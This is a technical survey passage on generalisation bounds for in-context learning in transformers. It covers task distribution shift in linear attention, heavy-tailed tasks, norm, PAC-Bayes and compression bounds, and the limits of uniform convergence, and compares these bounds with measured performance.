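Symmetrisation swaps training prompts with imaginary fresh ones, which is valid only if both come from one distribution. For linear attention we can calculate what happens otherwise. Take standard Gaussian inputs and unlimited training tasks, and let coordinate $i$ of $w$ have variance $c_i$ in training. The best $\Gamma$ is then diagonal, with entries

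$$\gamma_i=\frac{n\,c_i}{(n+1)\,c_i+\sum_jc_j+\sigma^2}.$$

The trained model shrinks its estimate most in the directions in which the training tasks varied least. Suppose $d=20$, $n=40$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and the test tasks have variance 1.9 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other ten. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 20 above the noise.

| Training tasks | Error above the noise |
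|---|---|
| same variances as the test tasks | 5.2 |
| variance 1 in every direction | 7.1 |
| strong and weak directions swapped | 16.7 |

Longer prompts help if training uses them too, because every $\gamma_i$ tends to 1 when $c_i$ is positive. With 4,000 examples, the swapped model has an error of 0.15 and the matched one 0.11. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) also finds that dependence on the task distribution fades as the context grows.

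A change in the input distribution is worse. With very long prompts, $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$, the inverse of the training inputs' covariance. If the test inputs have covariance $2\Lambda$, the model's answer is twice the right one, so its error is the same as if it always predicted zero, and more examples don't help. The change would not affect least squares.

With finitely many tasks the calculation is harder. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, solve it for linear attention in high dimensions, with $T$ distinct tasks that can each appear in several prompts. The test error is a term that depends on the test tasks only through their total variance, plus the inner product of the test covariance with a matrix $\mathcal K$. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as the training covariance, but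 its eigenvalues come in the opposite order, so test tasks that vary mostly along weak training directions have a large error. (The proof of the reversed order requires more than $d^2$ prompts. Letey and colleagues conjecture it otherwise.)

One surprising consequence is that adding distinct training tasks can increase the error on badly aligned test tasks. Another is that when distinct tasks are scarce, the best training distribution can be more concentrated on the strong directions than the test distribution, because the model then learns a few directions well instead of many badly. This advantage weakens as $T$ grows.

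Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer and varied the test covariance. Their misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured error, but the much simpler $\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, where $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the test and training task covariances, reached 0.96. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the exact formula for real transformers.

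For a general model, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* shows that the test risk is at most $M$ times the population risk if the test distribution never has more than $M$ times the density of the training distribution at any task. This bound is very loose. If the training tasks are standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions and the test tasks have half the variance, then $M=2^{10}=1{,}024$, although the error of the linear-attention model falls from 7.1 to 3.7. If the test tasks have even slightly more variance than the training tasks, $M$ is infinite.

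### Training on part of the task space

If $c_i=0$, then $\gamma_i=0$ for every $n$, and long prompts no longer rescue the model. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, study this case. Their training tasks lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, and their test tasks lie in another subspace at an angle $\theta$ to it. As the prompts grow without limit, the test risk of linear attention tends to

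$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

With $r=5$ and an angle of 45 degrees, the model misses half of the signal's variance.

The result changes if the training tasks come from two orthogonal subspaces, half from each. For prompts of the same length in training and testing, the error above the noise is then

$$\frac{r\,(1+2r+2\sigma^2)}{n+1+2r+2\sigma^2}$$

at every angle between the two subspaces, even though no training task lies there. With $r=5$, no noise and 200 examples, this is 0.26, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

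This result does not require a union of subspaces, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as a benefit of training on one rather than on a single Gaussian. The linear model's training loss depends on the tasks only through the average of $ww^\top$, so a single Gaussian spread evenly over all $2r$ directions would produce the same model. Success depends on whether the training tasks span the directions that the test tasks use. A density ratio does not measure this, because it is infinite for the intermediate subspaces whether or not the model succeeds on them.

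GPT-2-type models behaved the same way in experiments with $d=20$, $r=5$ and 150 noiseless examples. After training on one subspace, their error matched the formula for linear attention. The prompt contained enough information for least squares to be exact, but the transformer had learned a procedure that works only inside the training subspace. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions. A model trained on multiples of one cosine failed on mixtures of three, while a model trained on multiples of each of the three separately handled the mixtures.

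### Contexts drawn from a meta-distribution

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats training on part of the task space as *domain generalisation*, in which a predictor learns from several distributions and is then applied to a new one. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, prove a bound in this framework for a form of linear attention. They draw $T$ context distributions from a meta-distribution (a distribution over distributions) and draw inputs and labels from each. The model receives a query and the sampled inputs from its context, but not their labels.

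For an exact empirical risk minimiser with $T^3$ samples per context, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$T^{-\xi/(2\xi+\gamma/(\gamma-1))}\,(\log T)^3.$$

Here $\gamma>1$ describes how far the contexts may differ. The density ratio between a context and a fixed Gaussian must have a finite moment of order $\gamma$, suitably averaged over contexts. $\xi$ reflects how quickly the attention kernel's sensitivity falls from one input coordinate to the next. With $\xi=1$, the rate is $T^{-1/4}$ for $\gamma=2$ and only $T^{-1/13}$ for $\gamma=1.1$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A large $\xi$ brings the rate close to $T^{-1/2}$. Liu and Zhou report fast spectral decay in the attention weights of large language models, which they take as support for a large $\xi$. The required number of samples is less realistic, since 1,000 contexts would need a billion samples each.

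The Gaussian here is only a reference for the proof, so the density ratio can be unbounded, which is a real improvement on the factor $M$. Liu and Zhou describe the result as robustness to distribution shift. That is fair for shifts between contexts, but the theorem still assumes that training and test contexts come from one fixed meta-distribution, so it does not cover a change in the meta-distribution. It also bounds only the average error over contexts, although a remark in the paper suggests that it bounds the error for each context.

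The unlabelled contexts exclude the standard example. If the inputs are always standard Gaussian and only $w$ changes, a context without labels contains no information about $w$, and the best predictor always outputs zero.

### Heavy-tailed tasks

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities require bounded losses, and the finite-class bound requires averages with light tails. Both requirements fail if the coordinates of $w$ follow a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, whose density falls only as $|w|^{-(\nu+1)}$ and whose moments are finite only below order $\nu$. A few tasks with very large $w$ can then dominate the training loss.

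*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* assumes only that the tasks have a finite moment of order $q$. The finite-class step then has to work without exponentials. For $N$ random variables,

$$\mathbb E\max_j|Z_j|\le\Big(\sum_{j=1}^N\mathbb E|Z_j|^q\Big)^{1/q}\le N^{1/q}\max_j\big(\mathbb E|Z_j|^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

The factor $N^{1/q}$ replaces $\sqrt{2\log N}$. For 1,000 variables and $q=4$, this is a modest loss, from 3.7 to 5.6. But the earlier cover for linear attention had a metric entropy $\log N$ of about 3,900, so the factor grows from 88 to $e^{975}$.

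Chaining with the new factor gives an integral of $N(u)^{1/q}$ in place of $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$. For a class with $p$ parameters and $N(u)=(C/u)^p$,

$$\int_0^{\Delta}\Big(\frac Cu\Big)^{p/q}du=\frac{C^{p/q}\,\Delta^{1-p/q}}{1-p/q}\quad\text{if } q>p,$$

and the integral diverges if $q\le p$. So the number of finite moments has to exceed the number of parameters. For Gaussian tasks this is no obstacle, since every moment is finite. Choosing $q=p\log C$ even recovers the usual order $\sqrt{p\log C/T}$ in the leading term. But for Student-t tasks with 10 degrees of freedom, the largest whole-number moment is $q=9$, and linear attention with $d=8$ already has 64 parameters. The short form of the paper's theorem leaves the integral inside its constants, where the problem is easy to miss.

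Stopping the chain early makes the bound finite but nearly useless, because it shrinks only as $T^{-q/(2p)}$ in the number of tasks $T$. With $q=9$ and $p=64$, halving the bound takes about 19,000 times as many tasks.

There is a better repair when the prompts are independent, as they are in this paper. After symmetrisation only the signs are random, so the random-sign sum has Gaussian-type tails however heavy-tailed the data are. Suppose that the losses of two predictors at distance $u$ differ by at most $G(P)\,u$ on a prompt $P$ with its answer. The ordinary Dudley integral then bounds the expected largest gap by order

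$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,G(P)^2}{T}}\int_0^\Delta\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du,$$

which requires only a finite second moment of $G$.

Heavy tails still weaken the guarantee for a single training run. The paper's bound depends on the failure probability $\delta$ only through a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ if $\delta\ge Te^{-q}$, but through a factor of $\delta^{-1/q}$ if $\delta$ is smaller. At $\delta=0.01$ this factor is 1.7 for $q=9$ and 10 for $q=2$, which is the case of 3 degrees of freedom. The theorem also requires $\delta<e^{-2}$, so with $T=10{,}000$ tasks the logarithmic dependence is available only if $q$ is at least 12.

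### What heavy tails are good for

The same paper finds an advantage of heavy tails at test time. Suppose the model has learned the Bayes-optimal predictor for a task density $\pi$, and the prompt comes from a particular task $w^*$. The posterior distribution over tasks then approaches $w^*$, with an expected divergence of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\pi(w^*))+\log n}{n}.$$

For a one-dimensional task at $w^*=10$, $\log(1/\pi)$ is 51 if the density $\pi$ is Gaussian and 9.7 if it is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, with both scaled to variance 1. So heavy-tailed training tasks should help on unusual test tasks, but training should also need more tasks.

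The experiments broadly agree with this. For linear regression in 8 dimensions with 64 examples per prompt and unlimited training tasks, Gaussian training was best on test tasks near the centre of the distribution, and heavy-tailed training was best on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. For Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, which drift randomly around a mean, heavy tails helped on distant tasks and did little harm near the centre. In another experiment, which varied how strongly a process depends on its past, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error under the strongest dependence but barely changed it under the weakest.

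It is less clear that the theorem explains the regression result. With 64 examples and noise variance 0.25, ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor for Gaussian tasks, shrinks its estimate of $w$ by only about half a per cent. Even for a task vector ten times the usual length, this shrinkage would add only about 0.02 to the error, compared with a signal variance of about 800. If a Gaussian-trained transformer does much worse than ridge regression on distant tasks, the more likely reason is that it never learned to apply it to labels far larger than those in training.

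### A minimiser and a trained model

A uniform convergence bound on the generalisation gap holds for every function in the class, so it applies to any trained model in the class, regardless of how it was trained. Proofs of excess risk bounds also use the inequality $\hat R(\hat f)\le\hat R(f^*)$, which holds for an empirical risk minimiser but may fail for the output of gradient descent. For example, Li and colleagues trained transformers on only some positions of each prompt, and the transformers failed even on those positions.

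Theorems usually account for imperfect training with an optimisation tolerance, which lets the training loss exceed its minimum by a small amount. In the near-minimiser theorem of *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, the bound grows only in proportion to this tolerance, so a small shortfall in training cannot turn into a large one on new tasks. But nobody can measure the shortfall directly, because the minimum over all weights is unknown.

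The proofs can partly avoid this because they usually compare the trained model with one hand-built transformer whose error is known to be small. The trained model then only has to match that transformer's training loss, which anyone can compute from its weights.

The tolerance is not an issue for the one-matrix model $f_\Gamma$, because its empirical risk is an ordinary least-squares problem in $d^2$ unknowns and gradient descent with small steps converges to a minimiser. Training the value matrix and the query-key matrix as separate parameters makes the loss non-convex. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, still reaches the global minimum from a suitable initialisation.

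Softmax attention is harder, but there has been steady progress in 2026:

- *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) surveys the earlier convergence proofs. Nearly all concern a single layer, and the only two multilayer analyses it cites train the layers one at a time.
- *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one softmax layer from zero to imitate a single step of gradient descent. The dynamics reduce to two coefficients, and the training loss converges at a geometric rate.
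- *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), from October, proves exponential convergence for gradient flow. The proof sets several blocks of the weights to zero at the start and shows that training never leaves the resulting subspace. Ordinary random initialisation does not start there.

These proofs are hard to combine with the generalisation bounds. Zhang and colleagues and the logistic-regression paper both analyse the population loss, as if $T$ were infinite, so there is no generalisation gap to bound. A complete guarantee for a trained transformer would require a proof that gradient descent on $T$ prompts, with all layers trained together, nearly minimises the empirical risk.

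### Limits read off the trained weights

Norm-based bounds are most attractive when we insert the norms of the trained network, but those norms depend on the sample, and symmetrisation requires a class that does not. In the extreme case, we could define the class after training as the set containing only the trained predictor. Its Rademacher complexity would be zero, so the bound would imply almost no generalisation gap, which could be badly wrong for the best of the 1,000 coin-flipping predictors.

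A union bound over possible norm limits solves this problem. Before training, we choose the limits $r_j=2^j$ for $j=1,2,\dots$ and give the bound for $r_j$ a failure probability of $\delta/(j(j+1))$. These probabilities sum to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, we use the bound for the smallest $r_j$ that is at least the trained norm.

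This loosens the bound only slightly. In the linear-attention example on the unit sphere, a trained norm of 90 rounds up to 128, and with 32 million tasks the bound on the expected gap rises from 0.13 to 0.18. The smaller failure probability adds only about 0.0004. A finer list would remove most of the increase caused by rounding.

Deep networks also need a finer list of limits because rounding errors multiply. If the bound contains a product of 36 norms, rounding each one up by a factor of 2 could multiply the bound by $2^{36}$. Limits spaced by a factor of $1+1/36$ keep the total increase below $e$, and the union bound over all combinations still adds little because the number of combinations enters only through its logarithm. Bounds that use the singular values of the trained weights, such as those of Sakai and Imaizumi, need a correction of this kind too. Parameter-counting bounds can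 avoid it, because fixing a very generous limit in advance increases them only slightly.

### Natural-language pretraining

Web text is not divided into tasks, so there is no obvious value of $T$ to use in a bound. Documents copy one another and share authors and topics, so treating them as independent draws is a poor approximation. Words in a text can also depend on much earlier words. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* gives a bound in which the gap is of order $(\text{sequence length})^{3/2}/\sqrt T$ if earlier tokens keep a constant influence on later ones and on the model's predictions. Constants aside, for sequences of 1,000 tokens this falls below 1 only when there are more than a billion independent sequences. The paper tests its predictions only on numerical tasks and leaves language data to future work.

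When test tasks differ from training tasks, the evidence is also less encouraging for language than for regression. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments on language data in which in-context learning generally solved only tasks from the training distribution. They suggest that apparent successes on other tasks occur because those tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. Nobody has defined that span for text, so the suggestion is hard to test.

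A deeper mismatch is that the prompt serves a different purpose in the regression theory than in real language models. Liu and Zhou note that language models acquire in-context learning from general pretraining rather than from structured prompts, and that real prompts often contain instructions and no labelled examples. They also cite experiments in which random labels in the prompt worked nearly as well as correct ones. This is impossible in linear regression, where the labels are the only source of information about $w$. Where random labels work, the examples mainly help the model recognise a task it already knows, rather than learn a new function as in the regression theory.

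## How the bounds compare with measured performance

Nearly all the bounds for deep transformers are vacuous at the sizes people have tested. A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it rises and falls with the real error, but these bounds match only some of the measured trends. The number of training examples a model needs grows slowly with sequence length, as the better bounds predict. However, the measured error hardly depends on the number of weights.

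### Model size and the number of training tasks

Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and width 256 on noiseless linear regression. They used $d=5$, 10 and 20, with $T$ equal to $d^2$, $2d^2$ or $5d^2$. They drew unlimited prompts from each task, so only the number of tasks limited the training data.

The error on new tasks depended on $n/d$ and $T/d^2$. When both ratios were the same, the error curves for the three dimensions almost coincided, so at the same $n/d$, training on 25 tasks in 5 dimensions gave about the same error as training on 400 tasks in 20 dimensions. Two smaller models trained for $d=5$ also gave approximately the same curves.

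The parameter-counting bound of Bai and colleagues behaves very differently. The last column of the table gives its attention part, $\sqrt{L^2HD^2/T}$, with constants and logarithms set to one and $T=125$, the largest number of tasks in the size comparison.

| Layers | Heads | Width | Weights | Bound at $T=125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 256 | 9.5 million | 777 |
| 6 | 4 | 128 | 1.2 million | 137 |
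| 3 | 2 | 64 | 0.15 million | 24 |

The bound changes by a factor of 32 while the measured error barely changes. The bound is also vacuous in every row, because it is above 2 and the loss in the theorem cannot exceed 2 when labels lie in $[-1,1]$. At $T=2{,}000$, the most tasks in the experiment, the bound for the largest model is about 190, or about 240 with the feedforward weights included. Reducing the attention part to 0.1 would take 7.5 billion tasks. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the theorem assumes ReLU attention and bounded labels, while the experiment used softmax attention and Gaussian data.

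This is consistent with the theorem, which also has to cover models that have memorised the training tasks. With unlimited noiseless prompts, such a model could store the $T$ training vectors, use the examples in the prompt to find the matching one, and have almost no training error. Storing 2,000 tasks in 20 dimensions takes 40,000 numbers, less than half a per cent of the model's 9.5 million weights. If the class contains this lookup rule, every valid uniform bound must be at least as large as the rule's generalisation gap, however sharp the cover. Explaining the measured performance therefore requires considering which function training selects. Li and colleagues speculate that training favours an algorithm determined by the training tasks alone.

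The experiment's size comparison, however, covers only $d=5$ and at most 125 tasks, and three values of $T/d^2$ are too few to establish that the error falls in proportion to $d^2/T$.

The models also used their tasks inefficiently. In a slightly noisy version with $d=20$, ridge regression with a task covariance estimated from the training vectors was close to optimal with only 60 tasks. The $d^2$ in the transformer experiment still needs an explanation. The pretraining error of one-layer linear attention, which was of order $d^2/T$, doesn't provide one because that calculation used one prompt per task. With unlimited prompts, the linear model's training loss depends on the tasks only through the average of $ww^\top$, which can be estimated from a number of tasks proportional to $d$.

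### How much parameter counting could improve

A better proof could remove little more than constants and logarithms from the parameter-counting bound. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of order $Lp$ times a logarithm, and $Lp$ alone is about 114 million for the largest model above. A guarantee that uses only the depth and the number of weights, and holds for every data distribution, therefore needs at least on the order of 100 million examples.

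The proof uses the same kind of lookup as Edelman and colleagues' construction for heads with unlimited weights. With 1,000 tokens, one lookup sets nine labels. The new construction repeats the lookup in each of the $L$ layers for a number of groups proportional to $p$, which gives the product in the bound.

This result is for hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and it allows arbitrarily large weights. The paper excludes softmax because softmax can simulate logistic units, for which VC bounds are much worse. An analysis can avoid the lower bound by limiting the norm of the weights, or by using the actual distribution of prompts or the training algorithm.

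### Sequence length and hidden AND functions

Edelman and colleagues tested the dependence on sequence length using a problem with one fixed rule instead of a new task in each prompt. The input is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if three hidden positions all contain a 1. The model has to find these positions from labelled strings.

The experiments used one-layer transformers with 16 heads and width 64, trained on 50 to 200 strings of 100 to 800 bits, with 50 trials for each combination of sample size and string length. A trial succeeded if accuracy on 10,000 held-out strings exceeded 99 per cent at some point during 1,000 training steps. The smallest sample size at which more than half the trials succeeded grew more slowly than the string length. Every trial, including the failures, reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training strings. For example, at length 400, a model trained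 on 100 strings overfitted, while one trained on 200 learned the rule.

Identifying the three positions takes 17.3 bits at length 100, where there are 161,700 possible triples, and 26.3 bits at length 800, where there are about 85 million. If the required sample size grew in proportion to the number of bits, it would increase by a factor of 1.5 between these lengths. Square-root growth would give a factor of 2.8 and linear growth a factor of 8. Edelman and colleagues report only that the growth was sublinear, which fits their logarithmic bound but would also fit square-root growth.

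The logarithmic bound doesn't strictly apply to these models either, because their position vectors were trainable, and the entropy could then grow linearly with length. Even with fixed position vectors, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible error rate. Edelman and colleagues construct an attention head that computes a score for the hidden AND. If we insert that head's norms into their single-head bound and set the constants to one, the bound on the gap for 200 strings of length 400 is roughly 12.

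### Using the singular values of trained weights

Sakai and Imaizumi try to avoid the weaknesses of both parameter counting and norm-based covers by splitting each weight matrix into two parts. For a $D\times D$ matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, let $S_q=\sum_i\sigma_i^q$, where $q$ is between 0 and 2. This is the rank at $q=0$ and the squared Frobenius norm at $q=2$.

Now pick a threshold $\tau$. At most $S_q/\tau^q$ singular values exceed it, so the part of the matrix above the threshold has low rank, and counting its degrees of freedom gives an entropy of about $DS_q/\tau^q$. The remainder has Frobenius norm at most $\tau\sqrt D$, and a norm-based cover of it has entropy of about $\tau^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$. Choosing $\tau$ to balance the two gives, up to logarithms and for tokens of length at most 1,

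$$\log N(\varepsilon)\lesssim D^{\frac{2q+2}{q+2}}\,S_q^{\frac{2}{q+2}}\,\varepsilon^{-\frac{2q}{q+2}}.$$

At $q=2$ the entropy grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ of a purely norm-based cover, which makes the bound grow more slowly with depth. If errors in the lower layers can grow by a factor of $C^L$ by the time they reach the output, the cover needs a tolerance smaller by that factor. The bound on the gap then contains a factor of $C^{Lq/(q+2)}$, which is $C^{L/2}$ at $q=2$ and disappears at $q=0$.

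For rank-limited matrices, Sakai and Imaizumi state a bound that grows with depth only as $\sqrt L$, leaving out logarithmic factors. One of those factors is presumably the logarithm of $C^L$, which is proportional to $L$. Restoring it would make the bound proportional to $L$, like the bound from parameter counting.

A union bound over a grid of values makes it possible to choose $q$ after training, separately for each matrix. Sakai and Imaizumi tried this on BERT Miniatures, a set of released language models with different depths and widths. They calculated the main factor of their bound and the corresponding factor of Edelman and colleagues' norm-based bound, then divided each curve by its value for the smallest model. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with both depth and width.

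The test is weak evidence for the new method, because the best choice was $q=0$ for every matrix in every model. The bound therefore used only the ranks, which for the attention heads are at most 64 by design. In effect, the experiment shows that a bound based on a kind of parameter counting grows more slowly than a norm-based bound with a factor exponential in depth.

The main comparison does not show that the new bound is smaller, because Sakai and Imaizumi give no absolute values there. They say that the bounds are probably vacuous. The models' generalisation gaps cannot be measured either, because their training losses are not available. A rough estimate can be made for 12 layers of width 256 with full-rank matrices and 2,000 prompts of 80 tokens. With constants set to one, the rank-based formula gives about 119 and parameter counting gives 190, both too large to be useful.

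### Whether uniform convergence is the wrong tool

The gap between the bounds and measured performance may come from loose proofs. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even with the best possible proof.

Nagarajan and Kolter require a bound to shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the test error. Norm-based bounds can grow instead. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on images of handwritten digits, with one image per gradient step, until the networks fitted 99 per cent of the images by a fixed margin. The test error fell as the 0.43 power of the number of images. But the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more images, and the bounds grew as the 0.68 power. At these rates,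 ten times as many images would cut the error to 37 per cent and multiply the bound by nearly five. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove a limit on uniform convergence bounds that holds whatever norm is used. They consider only the predictors that the training algorithm actually produces on the given distribution and that have test error at most $\epsilon$, which is the smallest class a uniform convergence argument can use. For certain linear classifiers and wide networks, even this class gives a two-sided bound of at least $1-\epsilon$.

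A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate of each input equal its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the other 10,000 coordinates be Gaussian noise with variance 0.02. One gradient step from zero on 100 examples gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$. On a new input, the first coordinate adds 100 to the score for the correct label and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 20, so the classifier is wrong about three times in ten million.

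If we reverse the noise in all 100 training examples, the noise in each contributes about $-200$. This outweighs the 100 from the first coordinate, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. For nearly every sample, the class therefore contains a classifier that is almost perfect on the distribution but wrong on every example in the sample.

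This error is in the harmless direction, because the empirical risk is larger than the population risk, so a bound on $R-\hat R$ alone could still be small. But a class and its negative have the same Rademacher complexity, so $2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)$ bounds the largest gap in both directions and must be close to 1 in the example. Covering numbers and the Dudley integral give upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity, so they are vacuous here too. Nagarajan and Kolter also report nearly vacuous guarantees from PAC-Bayes bounds in their examples.

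Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails for the trained predictor $\hat f$ and apply it to a similar predictor $g$ instead:

$$R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)=\big[R(\hat f)-R(g)\big]+\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-\hat R(\hat f)\big].$$

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. In the example above, $g$ can be the classifier that uses just the first coordinate. This classifier is the same for every sample, and the other two brackets are close to zero.

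For linear regression with more coefficients than data points, Negrea and colleagues take $g$ to be the fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. They recover a useful risk bound under known conditions on the input covariance, having corrected an earlier version that claimed slightly weaker conditions. Uniform convergence can therefore still serve as one step in a proof, but the proof also needs a suitable $g$ and another way to control the other two brackets. For a deep transformer, it is not obvious what $g$ should be.

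The failure of uniform convergence also appears to conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that both results can be true, because the failure concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Learnability is a much stricter requirement, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that learnability can fail even when an algorithm generalises well on simple distributions.

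It is unclear how much of this carries over to in-context learning. None of the three examples that Nagarajan and Kolter analyse is a transformer, and they say that uniform convergence might work when training includes regularisation such as weight decay, which Edelman and colleagues used for their hidden-AND models.

Generalisation is also easier to explain when training uses each prompt only once, as in the main experiments of Garg and colleagues. The loss on each new batch, measured before the model updates on it, is then an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Generalisation is harder to explain when a model sees a limited set of tasks repeatedly, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

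### PAC-Bayes bounds for Boolean functions

PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter for a trained network in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of variance $v$ to every weight and bound the error of the resulting noisy network. The extra training loss is roughly proportional to $v$ times the sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the trained weights. The complexity penalty is of order $\sqrt{\|\theta\|^2/(vT)}$, where $\theta$ is the vector of weights and $T$ is the number of training examples. More noise increases the first term and lowers the second, so a flat minimum with small weights gets a good bound.

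Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, do not need to know the trained weights. Their target functions are weighted sums of parities, where a parity records whether a chosen set of bits contains an even number of ones. They build a transformer for such a function by hand and calculate its norm and sharpness. They then assume that the trained model fits the data perfectly and that its norm and sharpness are no greater than those of the hand-built model. In their experiments, the trained models' norms and sharpness were about two orders of magnitude smaller, so the assumption is plausible there.

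For ten parities of two bits each, in strings of 20 bits, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 training strings. However, this version uses an experimental estimate of how much the sharpness changes when noise moves the weights. With a proved limit instead, the bound needs about $2\times10^9$ training strings to be non-vacuous, which is about 2,000 times the number of possible 20-bit strings (1,048,576).

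The bound does better on trends. It predicts that the gap grows faster than linearly with the number of bits per parity, and more steeply when the function contains more parities. Lintilhac and Shaikh found both effects in two-layer transformers trained on functions with parities of one to five bits. These predictions are more specific than a parameter count allows, because the count is the same for every target function.

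### A preference for simple targets

The target function also matters in an analysis by Henry and colleagues, which compares an empirical risk minimiser with an idealised learner that draws weights at random until they fit the data perfectly. A large network can represent a small target network in many ways, so this learner is more likely to find a simple solution than a complicated one.

If the trained network has $L_s$ layers and width $D_s$, and the target has $L_t$ layers and width $D_t$, the required number of samples for a given error is of order

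$$L_tD_t^2+D_sD_t(L_s+L_t),$$

apart from a term for the size of the alphabet. For the empirical risk minimiser it is of order $L_sD_s^2$.

If the target has 2 layers and width 32, the requirement for the empirical risk minimiser differs by a factor of 64 between the largest and smallest networks in Li and colleagues' experiment, while the requirement for the random learner differs by a factor of 9.5. So a preference for solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space removes much but not all of the dependence on model size. This may partly explain why size mattered so little in the regression experiment, but the theorem is for fixed-precision networks that fit noiseless data exactly, and gradient descent only partly resembles the random learner.

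### Compression

A compression bound replaces the number of weights with the length of the shortest available description of the trained model. We fix a code before training. If the trained model takes $b$ bits in that code, the union bound for a finite class of $M$ predictors holds with $b\log2$ in place of $\log M$.

With $\delta=0.01$ and 32 million tasks, the model can take up at most about 923,000 bits for the bound to give a gap of $0.1B$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. That is about one bit for every ten weights in the model of Garg and colleagues. With 2,000 tasks, the limit is 51 bits, less than two 32-bit weights.

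Language models are trained on far more data. With a billion training documents, the same formula allows about 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes. The formula assumes that the documents are independent, which they are not, and that the loss is bounded. Log loss on text is unbounded, but mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction bounds it.

Compression must also preserve the model's accuracy, because the bound uses the compressed model's empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter note that such guarantees apply to the compressed network rather than the original.

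### Exact results for linear attention

For simple models we can calculate the generalisation gap directly and compare it with the bound. For linear attention on the unit sphere, with $d=20$ and $T=32$ million tasks, the tightest bound on the expected gap was 0.008. Fitting this model is a least-squares problem with 400 coefficients, so the expected gap is about $2\times400/T$ times the remaining squared error. That error is at most 0.05 here, so the real gap is around one millionth. The bound is several thousand times too large, even though it uses the true prompt distribution and no cover. Most of the excess comes from the bound's $1/\sqrt T$ rate, since the real gap shrinks as $1/T$.

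Exact formulas can also predict effects that a capacity bound leaves out. The formula of Letey and colleagues, for example, changes with the covariance of the test tasks. A capacity bound depends only on the class and the training distribution, so it gives the same value for every test distribution. But exact formulas require a solvable model and a known data distribution. They describe one layer of linear attention on Gaussian data, whereas the capacity bounds cover 12-layer softmax transformers, though the bounds are loose.
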